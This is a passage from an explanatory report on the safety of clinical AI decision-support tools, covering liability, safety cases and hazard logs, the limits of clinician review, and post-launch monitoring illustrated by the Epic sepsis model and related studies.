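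Medical Protection expects the directive to apply in Northern Ireland from the same date. A patient in Belfast could then have a claim against the developer that would not be available to a patient in Liverpool harmed by the same software fault. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, is reviewing product liability and was due to consult on changes in the second half of 2026.

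Under strict liability, courts would still face the hard question of how safe people are entitled to expect an AI assistant to be. An assistant that misses one clot in ten isn't necessarily defective, since doctors miss clots too. Developers might also protect themselves by adding more warnings and unlikely diagnoses to every list, which would give clinicians more to check and might make them take the warnings less seriously.

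Participants at a meeting described by Harvard Medical School recommended that clinicians remain legally responsible for care, and that AI companies accept part of the liability if health systems widely adopt their tools and the tools cause harm.

Hospitals and suppliers can already divide some of the liability by contract. NHS Resolution advises hospitals to require suppliers to carry adequate indemnity cover and to agree in advance how the hospital could recover its costs after a claim. Without such an agreement, an English trust may have to rely on a 1978 law that lets one wrongdoer claim a contribution from another. That law helps only if the developer is also legally responsible to the patient, which is uncertain for software. The Commission also recommends contracts that state which risks each side will control.

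A white paper supported by Medical Protection suggests another temporary measure, that AI tools give clinicians information instead of recommendations until the law changes. This might make it easier to show that the doctor made the decision, but it wouldn't necessarily make the decision safer. A summary with no recommendation could still lead a doctor to miss the clot if it left out the knee replacement.

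Good records would help a court work out who could have prevented an error. Clyde & Co recommend that clinicians who use a chatbot record why they used it, what they asked, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. That is reasonable for an occasional difficult case, but notes on 30 outputs, at one minute each, would take half an hour of a shift.

NHS Resolution recommends recording the version of the tool and any reasons for following or overriding its advice. Asking for reasons in both cases avoids making agreement the easier choice. Software could save much of this work by automatically storing the doctor's first answer, the tool's output and the final decision. The doctor would then need to write a note only when the reason for her decision wasn't obvious from the record.

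## Building the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Good records help to explain an error after it has harmed somebody, but a hospital writes a safety case beforehand, to show why it expects the harm from a tool's errors to be small enough to accept.

### What a safety case contains

For the assistant in the running example, the four parts might look like this:

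- **Claim.** Doctors can safely use the assistant to help diagnose adults who arrive short of breath.
- **Context.** The claim covers one version of the software, in a department with a known level of staffing, where every patient also sees a doctor.
- **Argument.** The project team has looked for the ways in which the assistant could harm a patient, and has reduced each risk to an acceptable level.
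- **Evidence.** This includes the assistant's results on last year's patients and the results of testing doctors with wrong outputs.

A safety case has to show the reader which claim each test result supports, so a folder of results isn't enough. Context matters just as much, because the old evidence may no longer apply if the hospital starts using the assistant for children or lets nurses use it to send patients home.

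*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes several kinds of argument. In a dependability argument, the developer shows that the system fails safely, for example by handing over to a person when it detects a fault. In a root-cause argument, the developer explains an earlier failure and shows that a fix has removed its cause. Suppose the assistant omitted a clot in six test cases, and the developer blames scanned letters that the software couldn't read. The developer should consider other explanations, then run the six cases again with the letters typed in. If the assistant now lists the clot in four of them, unread letters explain those four failures, and the other two need a different explanation.

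### From a stated use to a signature

The team starts by defining who will use the tool, for which patients and for which decision. Then it lists the hazards, or ways the tool could contribute to harm. One systematic method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry. The team takes each output and asks what would happen if it were missing, late, incomplete, wrong or attached to the wrong patient. Participants should include a nurse and a junior doctor who work nights, because they know what staff actually do when a screen freezes.

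Next, the team rates each hazard by how badly it could hurt a patient and how likely that harm is. A software error doesn't always cause harm. If the tool misses a clot, the patient is hurt only if the doctor misses it too, so the rating already includes an assumption about how likely the doctor is to catch it.

The team can easily hide that assumption. The NHS template for a hazard log, the record of these risks and their controls, has entries for "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls". Safehand, a company that trains people to use the template, reports in its *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2026) that organisations interpret both terms in very different ways. A team that treats the doctor's normal care as an existing control will start with a low risk, while another might start with a high risk and count the doctor as a new control. Both teams could reach the same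 final rating without asking how many omissions doctors catch.

The team then chooses controls. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, ranks them in order of preference: designing the hazard out if possible, then adding protective measures, and lastly relying on warnings and training. Finally, the team estimates the remaining risk, and someone with the authority to refuse decides whether to accept it.

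### The English standards and their revision

England has two standards for this work. DCB0129 applies to companies that make health IT systems, and DCB0160 to the hospitals and other care organisations that use them. Both date from 2009 and were last updated in 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Under either standard, a clinical safety officer oversees the hazard log and a report summarising the safety case. The officer is a registered health or care professional trained in digital safety.

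A maker can use one DCB0129 safety case for all its customers, but each hospital needs its own under DCB0160. This makes sense because the maker may not know, for example, that one hospital receives its neighbours' letters as scans. If the assistant is also a medical device, its maker normally also has to manage risk under ISO 14971. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that ISO 14971 covers risks to users and the environment as well as patients, and that its paperwork is mainly for makers and regulators.

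Many hospitals don't have the safety cases they should for their digital health technologies. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England, and 204 replied. Among the technologies with usable data, 17.3% had safety cases under both clinical safety standards and 70.1% had neither. In the median NHS trust, about a quarter of technologies had both.

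The 70.1% may be too high, because some trusts said that suppliers should provide the documents but that nobody records them. The 17.3% may also be too high, because the researchers counted safety cases without reading them, and they know of some that were barely altered templates or copies of another organisation's work. Safety officers typically get 9 to 12 hours of training, much of it online.

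Some trusts review old software only after a serious incident, but a fault can go unnoticed for years. Oskrochi and colleagues give the example of coding errors in one supplier's version of QRISK2, which estimates a person's risk of heart disease and stroke. The errors affected at least 260,000 people and went undiscovered for seven years.

Oskrochi and colleagues describe the standards as legal requirements, but NHS England says only that health and care bodies must, for now, "have regard to" them. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 mean that future versions of the standards could bind NHS organisations and IT suppliers more tightly.

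NHS England is revising both standards. Its focus groups in 2025 found that the standards don't deal adequately with AI. In a public consultation that closed in September 2026, NHS England asked whether its guidance should cover AI, whether lower-risk products should face fewer requirements, and whether people who aren't registered professionals could become safety officers. Fewer requirements for low-risk products would free up scarce time, but organisations would have to judge the risk well, and they could easily underestimate the risk of a record summariser.

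### AMLAS and the AI Clinician

Older safety methods assume that engineers can write down what the software should do in each situation. A machine-learning model works out its own rules from data, so its developers need other evidence. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for collecting it, developed at the University of York. AMLAS has six stages:

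1. Define the model's role in the wider system and the hazards it could contribute to.
2. Turn those hazards into safety requirements for the model.
3. Show that the data are suitable for meeting the requirements.
4. Justify how the developers trained the model.
5. Test the trained model against the requirements.
6. Test it again inside the system where people will use it.

If the hazard is that the assistant misses a clot, the requirement might be that it lists pulmonary embolism for at least 95% of patients who have one, including those whose operation is recorded only in a scanned letter. The third stage would then reveal if the training set contained no scanned letters.

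In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied much of this method to the AI Clinician, a research prototype that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive care patients with sepsis. They used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazardous decisions, then searched 984,269 points in past patients' records at which a clinician had chosen a treatment.

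| Hazardous decision | Times the situation arose | How often clinicians made that decision |
|---|---|---|
| Giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid when blood pressure is low | 29,089 | 54% |
| Giving the maximum vasopressor dose when blood pressure is high | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Giving no fluid when blood pressure is low and the patient probably lacks fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Giving the maximum fluid dose when the patient has probably had too much | 9,409 | 37% |

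The original AI Clinician recommended these decisions less often than clinicians made them, although for the third hazard the difference could have been due to chance. The team then retrained the model with a penalty for each hazardous decision. Clinicians had made one of the four decisions at 2.2% of all points, and the retrained model recommended one at 1.9%, a relative reduction of 12%, compared with 6% for the original model.

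The study is useful as an example mainly because a reader can follow each hazard to a requirement, a test, a change to the model and a second test. Its comparison with clinicians is less reliable. Some of the clinicians' "unsafe" decisions were probably deliberate. The records may have included dying patients whose low blood pressure doctors chose not to treat, and patients with certain brain bleeds may need high blood pressure. Festor and colleagues also had to choose cut-offs for high and low blood pressure, which doctors don't agree on.

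The penalty made hazardous recommendations rarer but did not eliminate them. A hospital could add a fixed rule that stops the software from displaying any of the four. A doctor with a good reason could still order the treatment herself.

Festor and colleagues call their approach "necessary but not sufficient". They did not test it on the ward or study how clinicians would respond, and left both for later. Doctors often adjust a recommended dose, as they did in Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis experiment, so a 12% drop in hazardous recommendations may not reduce hazardous doses by the same amount. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* makes a similar criticism of methods such as AMLAS, which help to show that the AI component is safe but don't fully cover how clinicians interact with it.

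The NHS has pointed to AMLAS as a reference for AI, according to 8fold Governance's *DCB0129 DCB0160 version 2*. The consultancy warns that adopting all of AMLAS could overwhelm safety officers with work that belongs in the maker's technical file. That seems right for most of its middle stages, since a hospital can't inspect how a company trained its model. But the hospital is best placed to do the last stage.

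### A hazard-log entry for the missing clot

Suppose the trust in the running example plans to use the assistant in two emergency departments, which together see 400 patients with a clot each year. The assistant omits the clot for 40 of them. As in the section on testing, doctors find 95% of the clots the assistant lists, 50% of those it omits and 80% when they work without it.

| | Patients with a clot | Missed without the tool | Missed with the tool |
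|---|---|---|---|
| Tool lists the clot | 360 | 72 | 18 |
| Tool omits the clot | 40 | 8 | 20 |
| All patients | 400 | 80 | 38 |

The assistant more than halves the number of missed clots overall. However, misses rise from 8 to 20 among the 40 patients whose clots it omits, and the hazard-log entry is about these patients.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The assistant omits pulmonary embolism for a patient who has one |
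| Causes | It can't read a scanned letter, it ranks the clot too low, or the triage note points it towards another disease |
| Possible harm | The doctor treats something else or sends the patient home, and the patient dies or suffers lasting damage |
| Severity | Major |
| Existing control | The doctor takes a history, examines the patient and reviews the list |
| Evidence for that control | Doctors found 50% of omitted clots in testing |
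| Likelihood of harm | 20 missed clots a year, 12 more than without the tool |
| Further control | The triage nurse asks every breathless adult about recent surgery, long journeys and earlier clots, and any "yes" automatically adds pulmonary embolism to the list |
| Remaining risk | About 9 missed clots a year |
| Owner | A named emergency consultant |
| When to review | After any change to the software, the records system or staffing |

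The estimate of the remaining risk depends on the assumption that the nurse's questions put the clot back on the list for 24 of the 40 patients. Doctors would then miss the clot in about one of those 24 and eight of the other 16. The trust would have to test this assumption too, and measure how many extra scans the rule causes. Unnecessary scans need a separate entry in the log.

If a safety case were based on the assumption that doctors still catch 80% of omitted clots, it would list 8 misses a year instead of 20. Because 8 is also the number without the tool, nobody would see a need for a further control such as the nurse's questions. The safety case would also list 26 missed clots in total instead of 38. The assistant would still be worth using, but 12 more patients a year would be harmed than the log predicted.

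Broad likelihood categories can hide the same mistake. On many scales, 8 and 20 missed clots a year would both count as "several times a year", so the log should include the number as well as the category.

The trust could reasonably use the assistant even with 20 misses in that row, since it prevents 54 misses among the other patients. But whoever signs the safety case should see both figures, because the 54 and the 12 are different patients, and a few questions at triage might spare most of the 12.

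### Whether a clinician's review is a real safeguard

The hazard-log entry assumes the doctor's review catches half of the omissions. Much of the published evidence doesn't allow even that estimate. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review, found that studies cited human oversight as one way they had reduced risk. None of the studies reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it.

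*Clinician in the loop*, an analysis in *The BMJ* by Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), argues that this kind of oversight shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In its example, a specialist sees a harmless cyst on a patient's thyroid ultrasound, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to needless and perhaps harmful treatment. Rejecting it means reassuring the patient, justifying the decision not to take a biopsy, and risking blame if the tool was right. Doctors already work at the limits of their time and attention, so the analysis concludes that patients can't rely on them as a failsafe.

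In a *Lancet* viewpoint summarised by Pakenham-Walsh (2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues call clinician oversight "symbolic reassurance". They argue that clinicians rarely have the conditions they need to question a tool properly, and that oversight by a single reviewer misses some kinds of unfairness. The second argument is harder to answer, because giving clinicians more time wouldn't help. If the assistant omits clots more often for women than for men, a doctor who sees one woman at a time can't notice the pattern. Abulibdeh and colleagues want communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems, and liability to move from clinicians to the organisations that design and use those systems.

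*The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* (Preston, Habli and colleagues, 2026) calls the clinician's review of an ambient scribe's notes a "fragile safeguard". The scribe produces its note after the visit, so the clinician has to check it from memory, perhaps after seeing several similar patients. She may spot an invented symptom but overlook a missing one. Hospitals buy scribes to save time, so she is also under pressure to check quickly. Preston and colleagues say that training and professional accountability can't make up for a workflow that makes checking difficult.

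Defenders of clinician review accept much of this. According to Duke Health's *Comment*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen argue that having a clinician involved isn't enough. They say human judgement can protect patients if the clinician understands the system and has time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that the clinician must be able to see the underlying clinical information and carry on safely if the system fails.

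For the breathless patient, this means that the doctor knows the assistant can't read scanned letters, has a few minutes to open them, and can order a scan of the patient without asking permission, and that the hospital has a scanner that works at night.

Another defence is that removing clinicians now would be worse. Rattan (2025), in *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?*, warns against overestimating human reliability and thinks clinicians may one day add more errors than they remove. But Rattan, an adviser at Medical Protection, says they are still essential, partly because somebody has to discuss uncertainty and consent with the patient.

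The two sides mostly agree that a doctor's signature proves little. They disagree about whether ordinary hospitals can provide the right conditions, and whether those conditions would be enough. The experiments described earlier suggest that such conditions help less than the defenders hope. The Lahore doctors had training, time and the freedom to reject ChatGPT's suggestions, but planted errors still lowered their scores. Experience didn't stop the NHS mammogram readers from missing cancers the software hadn't marked. However, neither experiment tested whether warning people about a tool's specific weaknesses would help.

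Some evidence also comes from real patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied an assistant based on GPT-4o in 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024. Most of its users were clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. Physicians reviewed 1,469 of the visits in which staff had used the assistant and judged that it had made a harmful recommendation in 115. Staff fully adopted 25 of these recommendations, partly adopted 42 and did not act on 48. Follow-up found no patients who came to harm as a result.

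So review stopped at most about 42% of the harmful recommendations. Staff may have ignored some of the 48 without noticing anything wrong, since they changed nothing in response to the assistant in 62% of all visits. But some of the harmful advice in the final notes may have matched what the clinician already intended. The assistant also removed or reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 visits, so it may have done more good than harm.

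A hospital can count on a check that catches only half of the errors, as long as it treats the check as a partial safeguard in its safety case. Toro-Tobon and colleagues are right that such a check isn't a failsafe, but "symbolic" is too strong a word for it.

### Evidence that would justify the credit

Until a hospital has tested its doctors with planted errors, it is safest to assume they will catch none of the tool's omissions. In the running example, doctors would then miss all 40 omitted clots and 18 of the others, for a total of 58. That is still fewer than the 80 they would miss without the assistant. If a tool would not reduce missed diagnoses under this assumption, its safety depends on clinicians to catch its omissions, and the hospital should know that before buying it.

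Price makes a related proposal, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). He wants the FDA and medical organisations to test AI tools with minimal oversight by clinicians, which would show how safe a tool is in a clinic with no specialist to correct it. Where clinicians still oversee a tool, he wants hospitals to give them a clear and limited role.

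The hospital's safety case should allow for uncertainty in the test results. If doctors catch half of the omissions in 150 responses, the true catch rate could easily be 42%. A safety case that used the lower rate would record 23 missed clots a year instead of 20.

A safety case should count a second reviewer as an extra safeguard only if she can catch what the first one missed. Suppose a consultant checks every patient before discharge, and the first doctors have missed 20 clots. If she found half of them, 10 would remain. But if she reads the same summary and the same list as the first doctors did, she may find only four, leaving 16. Assuming the two checks are independent would make the safeguard look much stronger than it is.

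The safety case should also describe the review as a task. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) does this for AI that reads head scans, setting out the purpose of the oversight, its goals and what could make it fail. One risk it lists is that staff may not know when to step in. For the assistant, the description might say that the treating doctor asks about recent surgery and opens any unread letter before sending a breathless patient home, and has at least three minutes to do so. If winter crowding cuts that to one minute, the test result no longer supports the credit given to her review. Data from live use can then show whether the catch rate has fallen.

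### Controls that do not depend on someone noticing

The best control for the risk that a letter goes unread is software that can read it. The next best may be a fixed rule, such as the one that adds pulmonary embolism to the list of possible diagnoses after a "yes" to a triage question. The nurse still has to ask the questions, but nobody has to notice that a diagnosis is missing from the list.

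Developers can also limit what a tool can do. *A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis* describes Symptio, which takes a patient's history before an appointment. One part talks to the patient and another turns the answers into medical language. This separation is meant to stop the software from interpreting symptoms too early in the conversation. A physician still reviews the result, but the developers didn't want to rely on that review alone.

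In other designs, the software selects which cases a person reviews. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a system for prostate scans that rules out cancer only when it is confident and sends uncertain scans to a radiologist. One weakness of this design, described earlier, is that software can be confident and wrong.

*Clinician in the AI Loop*, from the consultancy Hardian Health, criticises makers who use clinician review to push risk onto their customers. It praises software from Oxipit that reports normal chest X-rays by itself, while people regularly audit a sample. Hardian Health has an interest in this comparison because Oxipit is a client. Audits can reveal a problem with the software, but usually too late for the patients it has already misjudged. The safety case therefore has to depend mainly on the software's own accuracy.

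Even automatic controls can do harm. Suppose the trust hides the assistant's list whenever a patient's record contains a letter that the software can't read. Each year, 100 patients with clots have such a record, and the assistant leaves the clot off the list for 20 of them. If doctors see the list, they find 86 of the clots: 76 of the 80 listed and 10 of the 20 omitted. If the list is hidden, they find 80, so hiding it would cause six more missed clots a year. Hiding the list would help only if the assistant omitted the clot for more than a third of these patients, the same limit as in the section on testing. For this group, a better control is to show the list with a prompt to open the letter.

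## Monitoring the tool in use

The numbers in a safety case come from tests a hospital ran before relying on the tool, and they can go out of date even if the software doesn't change. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, lists the usual causes: changes in patients, clinical practice, devices, coding systems, disease prevalence, and data from other systems. Companies also release new versions, and staff who checked every output in the first month may only be skimming the outputs by the sixth.

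A clinician is unlikely to notice any of this, because she sees few of the errors. Suppose a neighbouring hospital starts sending its letters as scans, and the assistant in the running example now omits 20% of clots instead of 10%. A department that sees 200 patients with clots a year would go from 20 omissions to 40. But if it has 30 doctors, the average doctor would go from 0.7 to 1.3, and she might never hear about them. Sánchez similarly writes that a clinician may recognise an output that contradicts the patient in front of her, but not a score that has drifted across a whole population.

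### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells the records software that more than half of American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an area of 0.63.

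The area under the curve measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A model that guessed at random would have an area of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an area of 1.

To turn a ranking into alerts, the hospital has to choose the score that triggers one. The table shows the results in Michigan for alerts at a score of 6 or more.

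| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The tool flagged 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It correctly left 29,775 of 35,903 cases without sepsis unflagged, a specificity of 83%. Of the 6,971 cases it flagged, 843 had sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%, so staff had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

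The 12% follows from the other two figures and the share of patients who had sepsis, which was 6.6%. In 1,000 hospitalisations, about 66 patients have sepsis and the model flags a third of them, or 22. It also wrongly flags 17% of the other 934, or 159. That makes 181 alerts, of which 22 (12%) are right.

Even correct alerts were often of no use because doctors had already started treatment. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

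University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains why Epic's figures were so much higher. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said, generously but fairly, that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over how to define sepsis and its onset. A hospital could have found the same problem by checking how many alerts came before anyone suspected sepsis.

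### What has happened to the model since

Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses a different kind of model and that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

The new version of the sepsis prediction model performs better than the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old. With the alert set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, positive predictive value was 13% to 26% for the new version and 7% to 14% for the old.

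But the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or send staff far too many alerts. The study also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. In Michigan, that was 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught 42% of cases there instead of 60%. Doctors may already have been treating many of them, though, in which case an alert would have added little.

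A tool's measured performance also depends heavily on whether researchers evaluate it by patient or by prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospitalisations near Boston. When they took each patient's highest score, as most studies do, the area under the curve was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the area fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The second result is closer to what a nurse experiences, because she has to respond to each alert as it comes.

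Hospitals often silence repeated alerts for some hours after the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this and found that it greatly reduced alerts. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, however, silencing alerts for eight hours cut the area under the curve to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that patients who develop sepsis often set off an early false alert, and the silencing that follows blocks the later, correct one. A hospital should test the tool with its silencing rule in place.

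### A bias that the obvious check would have missed

Monitoring a tool by comparing its predictions with what happened later can fail if the tool predicts the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case, an audit of an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and primary care doctors considered the others in the top 45%.

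The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, as a stand-in for how ill they would be. It did not use race. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients, so a dashboard comparing predicted with actual costs would have shown nothing wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues also had patients' diagnoses and test results. At the score that qualified people automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients faced more barriers to getting care, so the algorithm rated them as needing less help. In a simulation that removed the gap in health between Black and White patients with the same score, the share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose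 from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers could see this because they had the scores for nearly 50,000 patients and a measure of illness that didn't depend on spending. Epic's model had a similar weakness because it used billing codes and doctors' orders as proxies for sepsis. So a hospital should monitor a tool against the outcome that matters to patients, even when the tool's maker uses a more convenient one.

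### What to record

Before launch, a hospital can run the tool silently, storing its outputs without showing them to anyone. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent run of the new Epic model at nine Massachusetts hospitals, which found no drift from week to week over nearly six months. A hospital can use results like these as a baseline for later comparison.

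Once the tool is live, the most useful records are the three answers from the pre-launch test: the clinician's first decision, the tool's output and the final decision. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, recommends keeping all three and looking for right decisions that became wrong as well as wrong ones that were corrected. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* (Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues, 2026) adds the software version, whether the tool was working and whether the clinician saw the output. Two of its four authors work for a company that makes diagnostic software, and nobody has yet tested the framework, but any investigation would need these records.

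| Measure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Overrides, split by whether the tool proved right | Whether clinicians reject its errors or its good advice |
| Time from opening an output to approving it | Whether anyone could have read it |
| Alerts per clinician per shift, and the share that led to action | Whether the tool asks for more attention than staff have |
| Missed cases and false alarms by patient group | Harm that an average hides |
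| What happened to patients when clinician and tool disagreed | Which of them was right more often, and for whom |

**Alerts per shift.** Kirchhoff and colleagues suggest setting an alert budget before launch, meaning the number of alerts each clinician can reasonably handle in a shift. In the four health systems, staff using the new Epic model would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. At three minutes an alert, that is one to two hours of work per case.

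**Patient groups.** Tuttle and colleagues found a similar area under the curve for men and women and for most racial groups, but the alerts' accuracy varied greatly with age. A single alert score caught only 19 of 54 sepsis cases among the youngest adults and wrongly flagged 32% of patients over 69 who didn't have sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found that performance also varied by place of care, with an area under the curve for sepsis within eight hours of 0.90 in emergency departments and 0.76 in intensive care.

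If an AI tool flags a possible clot but the doctor disagrees and orders no scan, the hospital won't know whether the doctor was right unless it later checks what happened to the patient. It could search its records for return visits, new diagnoses and deaths within 30 days, and phone a sample of patients who didn't come back.

The tool can also distort the outcomes used to judge it. Wong, Currey and colleagues point out that a sepsis alert may prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which can help make the alert look correct because those orders are part of the definition of sepsis they used. Early treatment can also prevent organ damage, which makes a useful alert look false. Having experienced clinicians review a sample of full records is slow, but it's the best check on both problems.

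### Reading a change in the override rate

A falling override rate alone doesn't show whether clinicians are still checking the AI's answers. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* reports that a new way of scoring the AI's confidence cut overrides from about 88% to 33%, and presents this as better agreement between the AI's diagnoses and clinicians' assessments. When the AI was at least 90% confident, clinicians overrode it only 1.7% of the time. They may have been right to accept the other diagnoses, but the rate would also fall if they had stopped checking confident answers.

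The invented figures below show how two very different changes can produce the same override rate. Each column covers 1,000 outputs.

| | At launch | Six months later, better tool | Six months later, less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 80 | 32 | 40 |
| Right outputs overridden | 70 | 48 | 40 |
| Override rate | 15% | 8% | 8% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 20 | 8 | 60 |

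In the last column, three times as many errors reach patients as at launch. To tell whether the tool has improved or the checking has lapsed, the hospital can have someone check a random sample of accepted outputs against the original records. In a sample of 200, the reviewer would expect to find about two errors if the tool has improved and 13 if the checking has lapsed. A sample of 50 is less reliable because, even if the checking has lapsed, there is about a 15% chance of finding no more than one error.

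Reviewers need to sample cases at random. If they look only at overrides, complaints and cases that went badly, they will miss errors that nobody noticed. They also need to work from the original documents, not the assistant's summary. A new mix of patients can change the override rate by itself, so reviewers should compare similar cases.

When a tool raises alerts, the absence of an alert is also an output. Two-thirds of the sepsis cases in the 2021 Michigan study were among patients with no alert, so even a perfect review of every alert would have missed them. A random sample of 200 hospitalisations without an alert would have contained about 11 sepsis cases.

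### When doctors stop using the tool

Monitoring should also show whether anyone is using the tool. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports the main results of a 2026 trial published in *Nature Medicine*. The trial tested SHAKED, a decision support system built on several LLMs, for four weeks in a busy emergency department. It covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study, although expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate and the researchers found no harm to patients. Patients in both units stayed an average of 4.9 hours.

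The odds that a doctor opened the software also fell during a shift, by 28% with each extra hour worked (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). At that rate, a doctor who used it for 60% of patients in her first hour would use it for about 13% in her eighth.

Yesil plausibly blames fatigue, but the number of hours worked can't show why doctors stopped using the tool. Late in a shift they may see fewer new patients or be busy handing over. The decline over four weeks could reflect fading novelty, or doctors learning which cases the tool helped with. The odds of doctors using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests they were somewhat selective. Doctors can sensibly skip the tool for simple cases, but if they stop using it at the end of a night shift, they may lose its help when they are tired and need it.

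Low use weakens the safety case as well. In the running example, the trust expected the assistant to cut missed clots from 80 a year to 38. If doctors open it for only 30% of patients, and those patients are typical, the number falls only to about 67. A manager seeing that result might conclude that the assistant doesn't work, when doctors hadn't opened it for most patients.

The hospital should therefore record use by hour of shift and ask staff about it. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) combined system records from eight months of consultations at Kenyan clinics with information from 42 staff. The logs can show when people stop using a tool, and the interviews may explain why. One possible reason is false alarms. The survey of radiologists using a bleed detector cites work on an "accuracy paradox", in which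 a technically acceptable tool seems poor to its users because the disease is rare and most of the alerts are false.

### Deciding when to pause

A threshold for pausing a tool is much easier to agree on before anything has gone wrong, because afterwards the people who bought it have a reason to wait for more data. Kirchhoff and colleagues recommend writing down how much deterioration is acceptable, who can suspend the tool and what staff will do instead. They also recommend treating withdrawal as an ordinary part of safety. Someone who can suspend the tool also has to be available at night.

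The trust in the running example sees about 100 patients with clots every three months and expects the assistant to omit about ten of them. The trust's rules might look like this.

| What monitoring finds | Response |
|---|---|
| 16 or more omitted clots in three months | Look for a shared cause within a week |
| 20 or more | Warn all users and restrict the tool for the patients affected |
| 25 or more | Pause the tool |
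| Any output attached to the wrong patient, or an update nobody approved | Pause at once |

If the true omission rate were still 10%, chance would produce at least 16 omissions in about one quarter in 25, and at least 20 in about one in 500. If the rate had doubled to 20%, the lower threshold would detect the change in a given quarter 87% of the time, and the higher one only about half the time. The lower threshold is therefore worth having, even though its false alarms will sometimes waste a week.

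The trust shouldn't pause the assistant at 20, because doctors would probably still find more clots with it than without it. In the section on testing, the benefit disappeared when the tool was wrong in one case in three, assuming doctors catch half of the omissions. If they now catch only 30%, the limit falls to about 23%, so the trust should pause at 25 rather than wait for 33. It should also repeat the test with planted errors every year, because it needs a current catch rate to set the right limit.

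Checking the incoming data lets the trust detect a sudden fault without waiting three months. If the share of records with an unread letter jumps from 5% to 30% overnight, the trust can act that morning, before anyone has missed a clot.

### Reporting errors and working without the tool

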